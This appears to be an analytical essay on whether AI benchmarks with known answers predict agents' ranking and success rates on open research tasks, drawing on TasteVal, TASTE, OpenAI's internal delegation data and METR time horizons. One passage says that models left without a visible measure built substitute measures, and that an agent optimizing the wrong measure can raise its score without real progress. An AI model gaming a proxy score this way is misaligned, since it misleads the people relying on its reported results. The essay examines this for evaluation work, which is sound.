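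Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, use a model to pick which of 15 candidate solutions an agent should run next. They found that models were unreliable at forecasting exact results, so they asked only for a ranking. On AIRS-Bench, where 1 is the best published result, the agent's average score was 0.684 when it picked at random, 0.711 when the model chose, and 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best test score gave 0.759, so the model with pilot experiments achieved 60% of the improvement available from picking better at each step.

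| Test | What the AI system chooses | What the answer key rests on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The next experiment | Measured scores of the best human expert | Opus 5.5 needs less than half the expert's computing |
| AI Research Preference Models | Which of 15 candidate solutions to run | Measured scores, scaled to a published best result | 0.729, compared with 0.684 for random choice |
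| TASTE | The better of two proposals | Preferences that researchers agreed on | 60% for the best model, 77% for people |
| IdeaTaste | Which ideas to propose | Papers that people went on to publish | Agents fall well short |

AI systems do well at choices that a measured score can settle within hours, and poorly at choices judged against human opinion or publication. They may be worse at choosing questions than at choosing experiments, or those human standards may be misleading. To find out, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of proposals, including some that experts rejected, and check whether the experts or the AI systems ranked them more accurately. If the models that lead on solved tasks also ranked these proposals well, the claim that solved and open tasks share skills would extend to choosing a research direction.

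### Ranking models and predicting how often they succeed

A benchmark of solved tasks can predict which agents will do better on open ones without predicting how often they will succeed. Suppose three agents score 50%, 70% and 90% on solved tasks, and 1%, 2% and 3% on open ones. The benchmark ranks them correctly, which is all a developer needs to choose between them. But using the 90% score to estimate the best agent's success rate on open tasks would overstate it by a factor of 30.

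Jaffe and Sherburn ran an experiment that shows both effects. On four of their tasks, they hid how submissions were scored and gave the model no validation data or scores to guide it. The model knew only that a hidden score existed. The table shows this experiment alongside the share of research items that two models passed on Into the Unknown.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, all tasks | Opus 4.8: 0.84 | Opus 5.5: 2.30 |
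| Into the Unknown, research items passed | Opus 4.8: 60% | Opus 5.5: 80% |
| TasteVal, four tasks with the measure shown | Opus 4.5: 0.14 | Opus 5: 1.12 |
| The same four tasks with the measure hidden | Opus 4.5: 0.057 | Opus 5: 0.54 |

In both pairs, the model that did better with a known answer or a visible measure also did better without one. With only two models in a pair, unrelated rankings would agree half the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on both Into the Unknown and PaperBenchX, which adds a little support.

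When the measure was hidden, the older model's multiplier fell to 40% of its previous value and the newer model's to 49%. If the reduction were similar for every model, a score on solved tasks could predict success rates after a simple correction. But the confidence intervals are 13% to 110% and 19% to 104%, so the experiment doesn't establish that hiding the measure has any effect, let alone a similar effect on every model. The human experts worked with the measure visible, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

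Newer models are better at nearly everything, so almost any test will correctly rank a new model above an old one. To be useful as a forecast, a benchmark of solved tasks should predict results on open questions better than a model's release date does. The best check would compare models released within a few months of each other. Some existing results are discouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE when they were among the leaders on general agentic benchmarks. Liu's financial simulations also showed that a benchmark without null cases can rank agents misleadingly.

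Success rates are harder to predict. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on PaperBenchX, passed 84% of Lee and colleagues' research items but produced no valid submission, and solved 3% of the unsolved Erdős problems. These tests differ in subject, scoring rule and choice of problem, and neither of the other two results could be predicted from the 59%.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on this second kind of prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will far exceed human ability. In that model, AI's improving research judgement can speed up AI research so much that each doubling of the speed-up arrives sooner than the last. Their data raised the share of simulations in which this happens from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that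 skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate as the skills it does measure. The forecast would be much less reliable if the ability to choose problems improves more slowly.

The claim about ranking would fail if models of the same age ranked differently on open questions than on solved ones. The stronger claim, about success rates, also requires the ratio between solved and open performance to stay roughly the same across models and fields. If that ratio drifted as models improved, success rates on solved tasks could not be extrapolated to open ones, even if the ranking always held.

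### Hill-climbing on a fixed measure

If AI developers mostly work by trying changes and keeping those that improve a score, known-answer bias would matter much less for forecasts of AI progress. A researcher trying to lower a model's prediction error doesn't know how low it can go, but can see after each run whether it fell. Benchmarks such as TasteVal reward this kind of work. An agent that has learned to pass an expert's score by trial and error might keep improving beyond what any expert has achieved.

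METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the finding but notes that this was not a controlled experiment, and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

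TasteVal also suggests that incremental work can achieve a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components, and 8% changed the structure of one. The experts' success without new components could reflect AI research in general, or it could result from choosing tasks that fit into 40 hours of computing.

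In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. They criticised agents' research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Nobody seems to know how much frontier research is hill-climbing. Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the shadow evaluations on unpublished papers, say they don't know what share of AI research is open-ended in the way their questions were. Even the hill-climbing part differs from a benchmark in at least two ways.

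Researchers working on an open problem usually have to build their own measure of progress. OpenAI's list of steps in its research process includes writing evaluations, designing improvements and catching bugs. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid their measure from Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, both models built substitutes in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its substitute scores often predicted the real ones badly. An agent that optimizes the wrong measure can steadily raise its score without making any real progress.

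Trials also take much more computing time at the frontier. Scoring a TasteVal submission typically takes under ten minutes, and every experiment can run on one graphics processor. Foster and colleagues note that a single frontier experiment can take days or even decades of processor time. Suppose that each change to a model has a 2% chance of helping. An agent that can run 100 trials has an 87% chance of finding at least one improvement, while an agent that can run five has a 10% chance. Success with many quick trials may be a poor predictor of success with only a few, because an agent with few trials depends almost entirely on picking good ones.

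METR calls tasks "messy" when they have features such as unclear measures of progress or a need to coordinate with others, and it found in 2025 that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn scored their TasteVal tasks on METR's 16-factor messiness rubric, averaging 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original set. By that standard, TasteVal is closer to real research. But they concede that the factors their tasks lack, including an unclear measure of progress, are among the most important in frontier research.

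A developer could settle much of this from its own records by checking, for each research direction, whether the team had a measure of progress at the start and was still using it at the end. Benchmarks with a numerical score would be sampling the right kind of work if most of the improvement in released models came from directions that kept the same measure throughout, but not if the largest gains came from directions where the team had to invent or replace its measure.

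### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the best data on how agents perform on tasks that working researchers give them. In November it estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone intervening, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

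These tasks come from real research, but they can still have known-answer bias because somebody has to decide whether the agent succeeded. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to do this and excluded tasks whose outcomes it judged uncertain.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes tends to remove open questions and keep those whose answers are easy to establish, and the benchmarks are built the same way. Running a program shows whether a crash has been fixed, but a request to find out why a new training method disappoints may end with a plausible explanation that nobody checks for weeks.

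Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents, of which 80 have a clear outcome and 20 do not. The agents succeed at half of the clear tasks and a fifth of the others. The true success rate is 44%, but the published rate, which counts only the clear tasks, is 50%. A few months later, the researchers trust the agents more and delegate more open-ended work, so only 50 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome. If the agents' success rate on each kind of task is unchanged, the true overall rate falls to 35% while the published rate stays at 50%.

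The error could also go the other way. A researcher who gets a useful answer may close the session, leaving no evidence of success, while one who doesn't may complain repeatedly, which the classifier can easily read as failure. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, and the new method may handle uncertain tasks differently.

Researchers also filter the tasks, since people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. Part of the rise could therefore come from researchers learning which tasks suit agents. Or agents may have improved more than the figures show, if researchers responded to each improvement by delegating harder tasks. According to the September report, people had also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous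 six months.

METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a given success rate. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes. He attributes the gap to selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and real work is messier.

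Selection alone probably doesn't explain the factor of 33. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of measuring them. Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he addresses, though real research includes such tasks too.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated benchmark trends would predict. This slower growth is a more serious problem for the forecasts than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would only delay a predicted level of ability, while a widening gap changes the trend. TasteVal's hidden-measure experiment found no evidence of such a divergence, but it covered only two models on four tasks.

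OpenAI could remove some of the doubt by publishing the share of tasks it classifies as uncertain each month and asking researchers to judge how well agents did on a random sample of them. If agents did about as well on those tasks as on the rest, leaving them out would matter little. If they did much worse, the rise from 23% to 46% would apply mainly to the part of research that most resembles a benchmark.
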